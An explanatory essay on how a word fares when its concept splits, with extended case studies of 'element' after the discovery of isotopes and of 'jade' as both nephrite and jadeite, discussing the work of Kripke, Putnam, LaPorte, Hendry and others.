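# When One Concept Splits into Several: Which Successor Keeps the Word

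## How one concept becomes several

A concept splits when people replace it with two or more concepts that divide its cases or uses among them. "Jade" names an ornamental stone that chemists have known since the 1860s to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. "Fish" once covered whales, which zoologists now class as mammals. "Planet" covered Pluto until 2006, when the International Astronomical Union, the body responsible for astronomical names, voted for a definition that excludes it.

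Philosophers and historians of science study such episodes under the heading of conceptual change. Each episode leaves one old word and at least two successors, meaning concepts that take over cases or uses of the old concept. What happens to the word is not obvious in advance. Mineralogists could have reserved "jade" for nephrite, and zoologists could have gone on calling whales fish while recognizing that they have lungs and warm blood. A natural guess is that the word goes to the successor that best serves the old concept's purpose, that is, what people used the concept to achieve. This guess is harder to test than it looks, partly because it can mean several different things.

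### Words, concepts and extensions

A word is part of a language, and a concept is what a speaker understands by the word and uses to sort things. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, but Gouvêa and Brigandt point out in *Conceptual Change* that one can trace how scientists use a particular concept without settling this question. One word can express several concepts. For example, "rabbit" usually means an animal but sometimes a coward.

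The extension of a term is the set of things the term is true of, so the extension of "rabbit", in its usual sense, is the set of all rabbits. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, warns that this is a severe idealisation, because a set either contains a thing or does not, whereas "tree" has many borderline cases, and it is not even clear exactly which cases are borderline. Reference is the relation between a term and what it is about. A theory of reference tries to explain how a term comes to have its extension, for example what makes "gold" apply to gold and not also to iron pyrites, which looks much like it.

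Two concepts can differ and still have the same extension. Putnam's example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", on the assumption that every animal with one organ has the other. A community might have a single word for such animals and never have asked which organ matters. Its members don't have to choose between the two concepts until somebody finds an animal with a heart and no kidney. Everything they have said up to then fits both concepts equally well. A term has what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called "open texture" when its past use does not settle how it applies to unforeseen cases. He argued in 1945 that even very precisely defined terms have it.

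Many splits begin this way, when people find one feature without another that had always accompanied it. In other cases, people notice that they have been using one word for two purposes, without having discovered a new animal or mineral.

### The causal theory of reference

An older view held that speakers associate a description with each term and that the term applies to whatever fits the description. If scientific theories supply the descriptions, though, every large change of theory changes the subject, and chemists before and after a revolution are not even disagreeing about the same substance. In the 1970s the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam offered an alternative, on which a kind term refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples people introduced it for. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, separates the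 theory into an account of naming and an account of borrowing. For the naming, Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, imagines someone introducing "gold" as the substance found in those items over there, or in almost all of them. Later speakers borrow the word from earlier ones and mean to use it for the same stuff, so a person who has never seen gold can still talk about it. Nobody in the chain has to know what the underlying nature is. Chemists eventually found that gold is the element with atomic number 79, and on this theory the word had been about that element all along. ("Causal" is a loose label for all this. The causal links run between one speaker and the next, and Kripke often called the chain historical.)

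Putnam's best-known argument for the theory is a thought experiment. On a distant planet, Twin Earth, the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 no one on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and an Earthling and a Twin Earthling might have had exactly the same thoughts about what they drank. Even so, Putnam argues, "water" on Earth already applied to H2O and not to XYZ, because people there had been pointing at H2O. Putnam applies the same reasoning to Archimedes. Suppose he had owned a piece of metal that passed every ancient test for gold but was something else. He would have called it gold and been wrong. Even without modern chemistry, he might have discovered the mistake by melting the piece and seeing it separate into two metals, unlike the other things he called gold.

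The causal theory works best when the original sample is nearly uniform. If a few items turn out to be deviant, speakers exclude them as fool's gold. If the supposition of a single kind is more badly wrong, Kripke writes, "reactions can vary": speakers may declare that there are two kinds of gold, drop the word, or respond in some other way. Similarly, Putnam says that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, it would have been correct to say that there were two kinds of water. If the sample contained enough different structures, surface characteristics rather than structure would determine what the word applied to. So when a concept splits, the causal theory does not by itself determine which successor keeps the word.

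The theory has a related difficulty even with a uniform sample, because any sample belongs to many kinds at once. A particular tiger is also a Siberian tiger, a feline and a mammal, and pointing at it does not settle which kind the speaker is naming it as a member of. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". Defenders of the theory, including Raatikainen, accept that some description has to help at the moment of naming. Putnam proposes that two samples are the same liquid if both are liquids and they agree in important physical properties, and he adds that "importance is an interest-relative notion". The important property is usually what the stuff is made of, but it need not be.

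Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, holds that the real difference between the two philosophers, whom others routinely treat as one, is that Kripke relies on essence and Putnam on interest. His example is aqua regia, a mixture of nitric acid with three or four times as much hydrochloric acid. It dissolves gold, which neither acid does alone, and this was what alchemists cared about for most of a thousand years. Someone who insists on chemical structure may deny that the mixture is a proper kind, since its exact proportions are not critical. For an alchemist, two batches were the same liquid if both dissolved gold. On Putnam's version, then, what people want from a word partly determines what it refers to, which gives the guess about purpose some support even before a concept splits.

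### What can become of the word

Philosophers discuss a similar case about personal identity, which Derek Parfit made famous. A surgeon divides a person's brain and puts each half into a new body. Two people wake up, Left and Right, each with the original person's memories and character. They cannot both be the original, because then Left and Right would be the same person, yet they could live in different cities. Picking one would be arbitrary, because their claims are equally good. So neither is simply identical with the original, although each continues much of what mattered in that person's life.

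The same logic applies to concepts. Two successors with different extensions cannot both be the old concept, and if their claims are equal, neither is. Asking which one is the *real* concept of jade is therefore pointless. The comparison with personal identity is limited because successor concepts are seldom exact equals, and because a community can decide by convention which concept gets a word, but no one can decide by convention who is a particular person. Not every correction splits a concept. A jeweller who removes a lump of pyrites from the gold drawer still has the old concept of gold. But when a concept does split, identity does not determine what happens to the word, and several outcomes are possible.

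- One successor keeps the word, and the others get new names or drop out. Homology, in biology, is the relation between parts inherited from a common ancestor. For a while biologists also counted mere similarity between gene sequences as a sort of homology. Similar sequences do not guarantee common ancestry, and, as Gouvêa and Brigandt recount, biologists eventually expelled that use.
- The word becomes an umbrella term, which covers all the successors together. This is what Putnam expects for "water" on an Earth with both liquids.
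- The word stays ambiguous. Biologists define "species" differently for microbes and for animals, and readers work out from the context which definition is in play.
- People retire the word. Neuroscientists once took the cortical column, a vertical band of neurons that behave alike, to be the building block of the neocortex. The properties that were supposed to mark columns off proved too various, or beside the point. The philosopher Philipp Haueis describes the concept as retired, useful now mainly as a warning.
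- The old concept survives in ordinary use beside a technical one. A chemist may keep "water" for the pure compound while everyone else, and the same chemist on holiday, uses it for what is in Lake Michigan.

These can occur together, since specialists may take one course and the public another. They also require different amounts of effort. Rose Novick, whose work Gouvêa and Brigandt discuss, argues that scientists tidy up a concept with several meanings only when it causes serious and demonstrable confusion. People are good at reading meaning from context, so they mostly tolerate the ambiguity. If Novick is right, a fair number of words stay ambiguous only because nobody thought changing them was worth the trouble, and any explanation by purpose has to be weighed against that possibility.

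### Three questions about one word

A whaler in 1800 who says that whales are fish raises three questions. The first is what "fish" referred to then, and so whether the whaler was wrong. The second is which successor concept will in fact get the word once zoologists have separated whales from the rest, and the third is which one should get it. People often answer one of these questions while believing they have answered another.

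Kripke and the philosopher Joseph LaPorte disagree about what "fish" meant in the past. Kripke holds that the biologist who denies that whales are fish "simply corrects the layman", with no need to suppose that the two have different concepts. LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that sentences such as "Whales are mammals, not fish" were vague in the language of earlier speakers. On his view, scientists made this sentence true by refining the meaning of "fish", rather than discovering that it was already true. Kripke and LaPorte agree about how zoologists talk today, so present usage cannot settle the disagreement.

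We find out which successor keeps the word by observing usage, and the results seem inconsistent. A review of LaPorte's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the lack of a consistent policy for such changes as one of the book's most interesting themes. Experts concluded that jade was two kinds of material but left the public's use of the word alone. We don't yet know whether people will end up calling birds a kind of dinosaur.

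Some of the variation probably comes from whether speakers rely on experts to apply a word. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, describes a division of linguistic labour in which people who wear gold rings want them to be gold but leave the testing to others. The experts' test thus becomes part of the community's use of the word "gold". There are no such experts for "chair". Speakers who defer to specialists about a word are presumably more likely to adopt their usage when the concept splits.

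What a word applied to in the past does not determine what it will apply to later. Kripke allowed that a name can shift from one real thing to another, so even if "fish" had never applied to whales, later speakers could have extended it to them. The use that speakers settle on also does not show that they chose well. What they should do is a question for conceptual engineering, which assesses concepts and deliberately revises or replaces them. The philosopher Jennifer Nado, who works in that field, holds that the chief virtue of an engineered concept is how effectively it serves some goal, not its accuracy. Reformers may still prefer a new word for even a very effective successor, because the old word keeps its connotations. Haueis, for instance, recommends "climate crisis" over "climate change" for people who want to advance efforts to limit the warming.

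### The purpose rule, and what "purpose" means

The guess about purpose can now take the form of a hypothesis. The purpose rule holds that when a concept splits, the successor that best serves the old concept's purpose keeps the word. It has one reading for each question:

- On the historical reading, the word already referred, before the split, to whatever that successor covers.
- On the predictive reading, speakers will in fact give that successor the word.
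- On the normative reading, they should.

Someone could accept any of these and reject the other two. If a word went to a plainly less useful successor, that would count against the predictive reading but not against the normative one. Functionalism about concepts, a related view, is more permissive than the normative reading. It accepts a revision as long as it still serves the old concept's purposes, and two rival successors might both do that.

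The "purpose" of a concept can also mean several things: what people introduced it for, what has kept it in use, or what its users need from it now. These may coincide, but they can differ widely, as they do for "cortical column". Neuroscientists wanted a building block for the neocortex, and the concept is now useful to them as a reminder of how a search for one went wrong. A concept may also have stayed in use because getting rid of it was more trouble than it was worth, which isn't a purpose in any interesting sense. Novick complains that much of the philosophical literature shows that a complicated concept is of some benefit to researchers now, then assumes that the concept arose or lasted because of that benefit.

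Not every sense suits every reading. What ichthyologists need today cannot have fixed what a whaler's word referred to in 1800, so the historical reading must rely on the purpose a concept was introduced for or the purpose that sustained it. The normative reading depends mostly on present needs, although people who must keep reading old laws and textbooks also need continuity now. Prediction depends on the needs of whoever has influence over the word, though habit works against them.

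Whichever successor keeps the word, somebody can think of a purpose that it serves well. If we then treat that as the old concept's purpose, the rule can never fail. A fair test has to identify the purpose without looking at which successor kept the word. The evidence for it is what people predicted with the concept before it split, and what they bought, taxed or forbade under its name.

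## Element: isotopes and the choice of atomic number

The purpose rule fits the history of "element" better than that of most words. In the 1910s chemists learned that atoms of one element can differ in weight. By 1923 their committees had chosen to define an element by the electric charge of its atoms' nuclei, not their weight. Nuclear charge almost entirely determines how an atom reacts, and chemists study reactions, so the more useful successor seems to have kept the word. But this supports the rule only if chemists already wanted the concept of an element for studying reactions before anyone knew of nuclear charge.

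Antoine Lavoisier, who with colleagues reformed the names of chemical substances in 1787, officially treated any substance that nobody had yet decomposed as simple. Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, finds a different notion in the way Lavoisier used names such as "oxygen". In this sense, an element is a component of other substances that survives chemical change and explains how those substances behave. Lavoisier saw that nitric, sulfuric and phosphoric acid all take up air as they form, and inferred that oxygen made them acids. He was wrong about acids in general, but the mistake shows that he wanted elements to explain the behavior of their compounds. Dmitri Mendeleev relied on the same notion when he built the periodic table in the nineteenth century. He reasoned that some property must pass from the free element into its compounds and determine how both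 behave, and he took this property to be atomic weight.

Chemists also needed atomic weights to calculate how much of one substance combines with a given amount of another. According to *Atomic Weights and the International Committee* (Holden, 2004), disagreement over the figures caused difficulties in trade, and the American Chemical Society appointed a committee in 1892 to report on a standard table. Chemists thus used the old concept both to explain reactions and to calculate quantities, and few people suspected that these purposes might call for different concepts.

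### How weight and chemical behaviour came apart

John Dalton stated in 1803 that atoms of the same element are alike and equal in weight. The physicist Francis Aston remarks in *Isotopes* (1922) that chemists had no positive evidence for equal weights. Every chemical measurement gives only an average over an enormous number of atoms. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that, although most calcium atoms weigh 40 units, a good many might weigh 39 or 41, but other chemists regarded this as speculation.

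In 1906 Bertram Boltwood at Yale discovered a radioactive substance that he named ionium. He found that if its salts got mixed with those of thorium, no chemical process would separate them. Chemists in Berlin tried for years and achieved no separation, even though their radioactive methods could detect extremely small changes in concentration. Chemists found other inseparable pairs too. By 1910 the British chemist Frederick Soddy was arguing that any supposed element might be a mixture of atoms of several weights. In 1913 he named such atoms isotopes, from the Greek for "same place", because they share a place in the periodic table.

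Lead provided a good test. An atom that emits an alpha particle loses four units of weight and moves back two places in the periodic table. One that emits a beta particle loses almost no weight and moves forward one place. Chemists who followed these steps found that uranium and thorium both decay into lead, but by different routes. Uranium first decays into radium, which has a weight of 226. Radium then emits five alpha particles in becoming lead, so this lead should have a weight of 206. Thorium, at about 232, emits six, which gives 208. Ordinary lead has an atomic weight of 207.2.

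Theodore Richards of Harvard, the leading American authority on atomic weights, measured 206.08 for lead from a Norwegian uranium mineral. Otto Hönigschmid in Vienna got 207.77 for lead from a thorium mineral from Ceylon. The uranium lead was also about half a per cent less dense than ordinary lead, as expected if its atoms are the same size but half a per cent lighter. Richards found no difference between the spectra of uranium lead and ordinary lead.

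Physicists studied non-radioactive elements with positive rays, which are beams of atoms that have lost electrons in a discharge tube. Electric and magnetic fields can sort these atoms by weight, so that each sort leaves its own line on a photographic plate. Chemists gave the atomic weight of chlorine as 35.46, but Aston's *Isotopes and Atomic Weights* (1920) reported lines at 35 and 37 and none at 35.46. About 76 per cent of chlorine atoms are of the lighter sort and 24 per cent of the heavier, which makes the average about 35.5, so the chemists had been listing an average weight that no single chlorine atom has.

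Chemically, though, isotopes were almost interchangeable, and the chemist George de Hevesy used this to develop a way of following an element's atoms by mixing in a trace of a radioactive isotope. In one experiment, chemists dissolved radioactive lead nitrate and ordinary lead chloride together in equal molecular amounts. The lead in the chloride that crystallised out was half as radioactive as the lead in the original nitrate, so the two sorts of lead atom had evidently changed places freely.

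### Two candidates for the word

"Element" could now mean either atoms with the same nuclear charge or atoms with the same charge and weight. Under the second definition, the two sorts of chlorine would be two elements, and "chlorine" would name the pair. Weight alone would not have worked as a definition, because chemically different atoms can have the same weight. For example, radium D, a radioactive form of lead, turns into polonium by emitting two beta particles, so both have a weight of 210.

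Nye (2015) mentions a debate about isotopes between Kasimir Fajans in Karlsruhe and Friedrich Paneth and Hevesy in Vienna. Fajans counted isotopes as different elements, and called a group of them that shared a place in the periodic table a "pleiad". *Paneth, Kant, and the philosophy of chemistry* (Ruthenberg, 2009) describes a 1916 article in which Paneth argued the opposite. Suppose a chemist has some lead of atomic weight 207.2 and some of 206.0, and regards them as two elements. Mixing them gives a substance of intermediate weight, say 206.6, which meets the usual requirements for an element. The chemist has apparently made a new element by mixing, and could make any number more by changing the proportions. Chemists would then have to give up the idea that there is a limited stock of elements that nobody can create. Paneth preferred to give up the requirement that samples of one element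 agree in every property. He proposed that two elements are the same if no chemical means can separate them once they are mixed.

Someone on Fajans's side could answer that a physicist with the right apparatus can show that the mixture is only a mixture. Paneth's argument persuades only people who already think chemical tests should decide what counts as an element, so it is an argument from purpose. Soddy reasoned similarly in *The Complexity of the Chemical Elements*, published in Scientific American, observing that isotopes would appear identical in all the tests on which chemists had most relied.

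Aston's reasons, in 1922, had more to do with continuity. Chemists could call each newly discovered isotope a new element, or they could permanently define an element as a substance with definite chemical and spectroscopic properties, whether or not it was a mixture of isotopes. He preferred the second option, which ties the word to atomic number, meaning the place in the periodic table and the number of units of nuclear charge. The first would have required a new word for substances like chlorine, given "element" a sense foreign to a century of chemical literature, and left the word open to further changes.

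Some chemists resisted defining elements by nuclear charge. Hendry reports that they saw it as a physicists' property with little relevance to chemistry, because nobody yet understood how it determines the arrangement of an atom's electrons and therefore how the atom reacts. Like Paneth, they appealed to what chemists needed, but they disagreed with him about which property would supply it.

The German atomic weights commission adopted the new definition in 1921, and the Committee on Chemical Elements of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry followed in 1923. Ruthenberg notes the irony that both bodies followed Paneth but adopted the definition by nuclear charge, which Paneth's 1916 article mentions without emphasis, instead of his test of inseparability. Relations between the two bodies were strained, since chemists from the allied countries had founded the Union in 1919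 and its rules excluded Germany. Their agreement is some evidence that the choice was not arbitrary, although they had access to the same literature, and Aston and Soddy both sat on the international committee.

The predictive reading of the purpose rule fits this case well, but habit alone would have favoured the same successor, since defining elements by nuclear charge let chemists go on calling chlorine and lead elements. Purpose better explains why they were willing to give up atomic weight, which had ordered the periodic table for half a century. They kept the table, which they used to predict chemical behaviour, and replaced the property that defined each place in it. The change also made little difference to calculating quantities. Except for lead, the isotopes of an ordinary element occur in nearly constant proportions, so a chemist weighing out chlorine could go on using an atomic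 weight of 35.46.

### Discovery or decision?

The committees decided what "element" would mean from then on, but on the historical reading of the purpose rule, the word already had that meaning. The causal theory of reference gives a similar result. If "lead" has always applied to whatever shares the underlying nature of the first samples, and that nature is a nuclear charge of 82, then the lead in uranium ores was lead before anyone examined it, and a chemist who denied this in 1913 was wrong.

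Waismann's idea of open texture (in German, the "porosity" of concepts) suggests otherwise. He introduced it while arguing against philosophers who thought that a statement about a physical object amounts to a list of the observations that would verify it. He argued that no such list can be complete because nobody can foresee every situation. For example, past use of the word "gold" does not settle what we would say about a substance that passed all the chemical tests for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. Waismann allowed that this does not happen with gold, but something very like it had already happened with lead, because radium D passes the chemical tests for lead and emits beta rays.

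Open texture is different from vagueness. "Bald" is vague because cases run smoothly from bald to not bald. "Mother" isn't vague in this way, but it has open texture. Until doctors could transfer an embryo from one woman to another, nobody had to ask whether a child's mother is the woman who produced the egg or the one who carried the pregnancy.

In *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, the philosopher Julian Schloeder uses isotopes to argue that Waismann was right and the causal theory is wrong. His example is Radium G, the old name for the lead of atomic weight 206 that comes from radium. Soddy wrote in 1913 that such end products should be "lead". In the same paper, he reported his colleague Alexander Russell's suggestion that Radium G was a different element that chemists could not separate from lead. Schloeder finds that for about a decade chemists used "isotopes of an element" and "isotopic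 elements" more or less interchangeably.

He argues that "lead" did not refer to everything with a certain inner constitution. If it had, there would already have been a fact about whether Radium G was lead, and scientists ought to discover facts rather than decide them. But the chemists of the time settled the matter by a decision, and he thinks they behaved as scientists should.

Schloeder supports the historical step by claiming that the publications of the period contain no trace of a debate about what elements really are. This claim is too strong. The University of Hamburg's list of Paneth's publications includes a 1916 reply to Fajans on "isotopic elements" and a 1918 note on the concept of a chemical element, which answers another chemist's paper of the same title. Aston also appealed to what the word had meant for a century. But this evidence weakens the argument only to a limited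 extent, because both men seem to have been making a decision. Aston treated the old meaning as inconvenient to abandon and described the rival usage as an alternative, not a mistake. Paneth asked how much agreement in properties chemists should demand.

The step about facts is weaker. Schloeder thinks that if the reference of "lead" had been fixed, chemists who adopted Russell's usage would have been changing facts for convenience. But redefining a word changes no fact about the metal. Radium G would have had the same weight and reactions, and "Radium G is lead" would have become false only because it had come to mean something else. Schloeder also takes scientists' freedom to define their terms as a sign that the earlier meaning was open, but people can redefine a word even when its meaning was settled.

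Hendry gives the best reply in defence of fixed reference. Lavoisier used the names of elements for things that survive chemical change and explain the behaviour of compounds. Of the properties that survive, nuclear charge explains by far the most of this behaviour. Lavoisier's methods of preparing hydrogen also collected atoms with a nuclear charge of 1, whatever their weight. Hendry concludes that, given the laws of nature, Lavoisier's intentions already picked out nuclear charge, although no one could have known this until the twentieth century. This is in effect the historical reading of the purpose rule, and it rests on a purpose we can document from long before the split.

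Hendry concedes that a name may have been partly indeterminate if people used it without these intentions. That could well be true of "lead" as a Roman plumber used it. But the concession supports Schloeder less on the chemists of 1913, who had inherited Lavoisier's way of thinking about elements.

The word "overwhelmingly" is a problem for Hendry because charge and weight together explain slightly more than charge does alone. Kragh (2011), in *The isotope effect*, points out that even the exact position of a spectral line depends on the mass of the nucleus. Lavoisier intended "element" to refer to whatever explains how compounds behave, but that intention doesn't determine how small a difference he would have ignored. This hardly matters for chlorine, whose heavier isotope reacts more slowly by a factor of only about 1.01, but it matters a good deal for hydrogen, one of the names Lavoisier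 introduced.

### Hydrogen

Deuterium, an isotope of hydrogen that chemists identified in the 1930s, weighs about twice as much as the ordinary isotope, protium. An extra neutron makes less difference to a nucleus that is already heavy, so no other element has isotopes that behave so differently. Heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of protium, slows various metabolic processes by a factor of six or seven, enough to kill fish. The German chemist Ida Noddack argued that the two isotopes were not chemically identical because electrolysis separates them, and she proposed a system of about 260 isotope-elements.

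Under Paneth's 1916 definition, there was a good case for calling protium and deuterium two elements, provided that electrolysis counts as a chemical means of separation. The definition the committees had adopted makes them one element, and chemists kept to it. But chemists also gave the isotopes of hydrogen their own names, including "tritium" for a third, radioactive one, which they never did for the two stable isotopes of chlorine. "Hydrogen" thus became a general term for atoms that chemists distinguish by name when the difference matters to them.

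If chemists had considered hydrogen by itself, their interest in reactions would have given them a reason to recognise two elements. They kept it as one, which fits the purpose rule only if the relevant purpose is that of the whole system of elements, where one awkward case is less trouble than 260 entries. Hendry takes roughly this view and calls the isotope effect in hydrogen "a monster, not a paradigm". He is probably right that counting deuterium as hydrogen was the natural choice given how isotopes behave in general. But by the 1930s the definition was already a decade old, and habit would have been a reason to keep it anyway.

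In a thought experiment of LaPorte's that Hendry discusses, some scientists leave Earth before isotopes are discovered and reach a planet whose rivers and lakes are heavy water. They see fish from Earth die in it and conclude that it is not water. Meanwhile, their colleagues at home discover isotopes and decide that deuterium is hydrogen and heavy water is water. LaPorte holds that the travellers made no mistake, because earlier use had left the matter open. Hendry answers that the interests that make weight irrelevant to the identity of elements also apply to compounds. Yet the travellers had the same interest in explaining how substances behave, and atomic weight explained why the fish had died. Chemists on Earth happened to find isotopes first in thorium and lead, where weight makes almost no chemical difference. If they had found deuterium first, the same interest might have led them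 to the finer concept.

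## Jade: one word kept for two minerals

Something similar to LaPorte's imaginary case of the travellers and heavy water happened in China in the eighteenth century. People who had carved one kind of stone for thousands of years began to import another from Burma that looked rather like it and took a similar polish. In English both are now called "jade". Philosophers tend to give a brief account of this history that is wrong in several parts, and the corrections affect what the case can show about purpose. In their account, there was one stone and one word for it until a French chemist discovered in 1863 that the stone was really two minerals, and everyone went on calling both jade.

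### Yu and the Burmese stone

Translators usually render the Chinese word *yu* as "jade". Barnes (2018), in *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context*, gives its traditional meaning as "beautiful stones" worth making into ritual objects and ornaments. The word is most closely associated with nephrite, especially the white nephrite collected from rivers near Hetian, in the far west of China. But Liu, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Bangle*, a history of the names of jade, also list agate, turquoise and lapis lazuli as *yu*. They compare the word to "pearl", which buyers apply to several different things without getting confused.

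"Yu" may once have had a narrower meaning. The geologist Wen Guang believed that it originally meant only tremolite, the chief mineral in most nephrite, and complained in 1989 that people had stretched the word until it meant nothing. He and Jing Zhichun later analysed 268 Neolithic objects that archaeologists had listed as yu. Barnes reports that 204 were nephrite and the other 64 were of 21 other kinds of rock and mineral. The analysis shows what Neolithic people carved and what archaeologists call yu, but not what anyone called the stones at the time.

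Small amounts of the Burmese stone that mineralogists now call jadeite reached China from the thirteenth century onwards, and regular trade began after 1784. The Chinese named it *fei cui*, after the kingfisher. Liu and colleagues cite a historian who found this name in use in the border province of Yunnan by 1719. The scholar Ji Yun, writing in the 1790s or shortly before, recalled that when he was younger people had not treated fei cui as jade, but as just a stone with "jade" added to its name. By the time he wrote, it cost far more than what he called real jade, partly because the imperial court had developed a passion for it. Chinese buyers could therefore tell the two stones apart, and cared about the difference, decades before any chemist analysed either.

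### A stone for the kidneys

The European word has a separate history. In the sixteenth century, Spaniards in Mexico and Central America found people wearing beads of a green stone that Nahuatl speakers called *chalchihuitl*. The Spaniards believed that it treated pains in the side and named it *piedra de la yjada*, "stone of the loin". Nicolás Monardes, a doctor in Seville who never visited the Americas, recommended it for kidney disease in a 1565 book, and his Latin translator rendered the name as *lapis nephriticus*, from the Greek for kidney. Liu and colleagues found no direct evidence that the Aztecs told the Spaniards about such a cure.

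In French the Spanish name became *l'ejade*, a feminine noun. The writer Vincent Voiture used this form in letters of 1633, after a friend had sent him one of these stones for his illness. Later writers wrongly divided it as *le jade*, which is masculine. The lexicographer James Murray worked this out in 1900 from Voiture's letters. English speakers borrowed the shortened form in the eighteenth century.

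By then Europeans were using the word "jade" for a different stone. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name*, an excerpt from a book by one of its curators, the American sources had disappeared by the middle of the seventeenth century. Europeans forgot the material but remembered the name, and applied it to the carvings then arriving from China, which were largely nephrite. Mineralogists meanwhile shortened the Latin name to "nephrite" and used that for the Chinese stone too.

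### Damour's analyses

In 1846 the chemist Alexis Damour published an analysis of a milky white jade, cut in India from stone that probably came from China. He found that it had the composition of tremolite. He also noted that "jade" was a generic name for at least three sorts of hard, tough stone that mineralogists had hardly studied, and that two of these seemed to be mixed rocks. So even before the split, experts did not think all jade was the same mineral.

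In 1860 British and French soldiers looted the Summer Palace outside Beijing, and bright green jade carvings began to appear in Paris. Damour wondered whether this green jade differed from the white only in colour. In 1863 he reported that it was a different mineral, a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and named it jadeite. In 1881 he found that Burmese jadeite was the same mineral as the old American stone. The word "nephrite" comes from the Latin name of that American stone but now refers to the other mineral. The American stone, which Europeans called jade first, is now called jadeite, a name that sounds like a derivative of "jade".

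The two differ in almost everything a chemist would measure, as the figures that Barnes collects make clear:

| | Nephrite | Jadeite |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Ca₂(Mg,Fe)₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂ | NaAlSi₂O₆ |
| Mineral group | Amphibole | Pyroxene |
| Structure of the stone | Matted fibres | Interlocking, mostly blocky crystals |
| Density (g/cm³) | 2.9–3.01 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Hardness (Mohs scale) | 6–6.5 | 6–7 |

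Hardness here means resistance to scratching, and quartz, at 7, is harder than most jade. Both jade stones are unusually tough, meaning that they do not break easily, even under a hammer. Nephrite is the tougher of the two because its fibres are matted together. A carver can therefore cut very thin and intricate shapes in either stone with little risk of breakage. But neither can be chipped into shape like flint, so the carver has to grind it slowly with abrasives, and the labour adds to the price.

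Strictly speaking, the two jades are rocks. Nephrite consists mainly of tremolite or the closely related actinolite. The other jade consists mostly of the mineral jadeite, and geologists call it jadeitite. The French mineralogist Alfred Lacroix insisted on distinguishing the mineral from the rock in 1930, but jewellers went on calling both "jadeite", and they are still arguing about the consequences.

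### Whether the newcomer was jade all along

Putnam brought jade into philosophy in *The meaning of 'meaning'* as a real example of a term that applies to two kinds with different hidden structures, as "water" would if Earth had both H2O and XYZ, the similar liquid he imagined. On this view, "jade" already applied to both minerals in 1863, so there was no need to choose between them.

Putnam added that the Chinese do not recognize a difference, which is false. A more serious problem is that his treatment works only if the samples included both stones, and for most of Chinese history jadeite was missing. Putnam could reply by appealing to people's interests. Hacking notes that when Putnam considered whether a sample with a single isotope of iron is the same substance as ordinary iron, he answered that it may depend on our interests. If a carver's interests settle the matter, fei cui (jadeite)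 was yu (jade) before any of it reached China. But then the people Ji Yun remembered were mistaken when they refused to treat it as jade, and it is hard to see what their mistake was, since they knew how the stone looked and carved but did not think highly of it.

LaPorte instead concludes from the same history that speakers choose which successor keeps a word, within limits set by the word's past use. The arrival of the Burmese stone resembles Putnam's story of Twin Earth, with nephrite in place of water and jadeite in place of XYZ. The Chinese came to accept jadeite as yu, although applying Putnam's verdict about XYZ would have meant rejecting it, however much it looked like yu. LaPorte argues that the word had open texture, so its earlier use had not settled the question, and the Chinese would not have been wrong to keep the word for nephrite alone.

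Ji Yun's remark supports LaPorte up to a point, because it describes a change in usage without suggesting that people had learned anything new about the stone's composition. A defender of fixed reference can still say that "yu" used to mean nephrite and that people later widened its meaning. Ji Yun's wording is compatible with this, since he calls fei cui a precious jade but then compares its price with that of real jade. Another objection is that "yu" had always meant any beautiful stone worth carving. In that case, fei cui counted as "yu" once enough people found it beautiful, and speakers had no decision to make about the word's meaning. LaPorte's argument requires "yu" to have been narrower than "beautiful stone" but broader than "nephrite". Dealers may well have used it that way when they talked about real jade, but one scholar's recollection is weak evidence that they did.

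*The contingencies of ambiguity* (Hacking, 2007) corrects the European half of the story. In Hacking's account, the stone the Spaniards named was jadeite, and in 1758 the Swedish mineralogist Axel von Cronstedt used "Nephrit" for what had been *lapis nephriticus*. Hacking thinks mineralogists probably had samples of nephrite by then, but he is not certain. *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* (Hughes, Leelawatanasuk et al., 2012) draws on his account.

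This makes it hard to find out what "jade" really meant by going back to the first samples. If the first samples were the American beads, the causal theory suggests that "jade" meant jadeite all along and that the nephrite carvings of China were false jade. If we start from the Chinese carvings that Europeans came to call jade a century later, nephrite is the true jade and jadeite is false jade. Europeans drew neither conclusion, even after 1881, when they could have known that jadeite had been called jade first. The collector Charles Hardinge complained in 1961 that "jadeite" was an insulting name because it suggests a substitute for something finer, but he wanted to reform the mineral names, not to take the word "jade" away from nephrite. Hacking's history suggests that "jade" came to cover these two stones, and not some other pair, largely because of a doubtful medical theory, a slip in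 French and the exhaustion of a supply, none of which has much to do with which concept served anyone best.

The philosopher Françoise Longy thinks that LaPorte's appeal to open texture doesn't solve the puzzle. Until the 1860s, she says, "jade" had all the characteristics of a natural-kind term, like "gold" on the causal theory. Now it applies to both of two chemical kinds. Longy uses thought experiments about further materials to test the obvious explanation, that "jade" has become a descriptive word meaning roughly "tough, translucent stone that takes a fine polish". If it had, it would automatically apply to any new material that fitted the description, but she expects us to hesitate. In her view, the features people associate with jade help them recognize it but don't define it.

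Longy concludes that today's "jade" is still a natural-kind term, and that jade is a natural kind, though not a scientific one. In her view, philosophers have used one notion of natural kind for two conflicting purposes. Scientific kinds need the single structure that chemists look for, while common kinds have to support everyday inferences and explanations. Jade does support them, because someone who has learned how one piece behaves under the grinding wheel knows a good deal about how the next will behave. Longy thinks the two sorts of kind can have different names, so the common kind keeps "jade" and chemists coin "jadeite" for the kind that interests them. She has since worked on a broader theory with three others, and in *Natural kinds* (Barberousse, Longy and colleagues, 2020) they argue that the ingredients for a coherent account are already available but still have to be combined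 properly.

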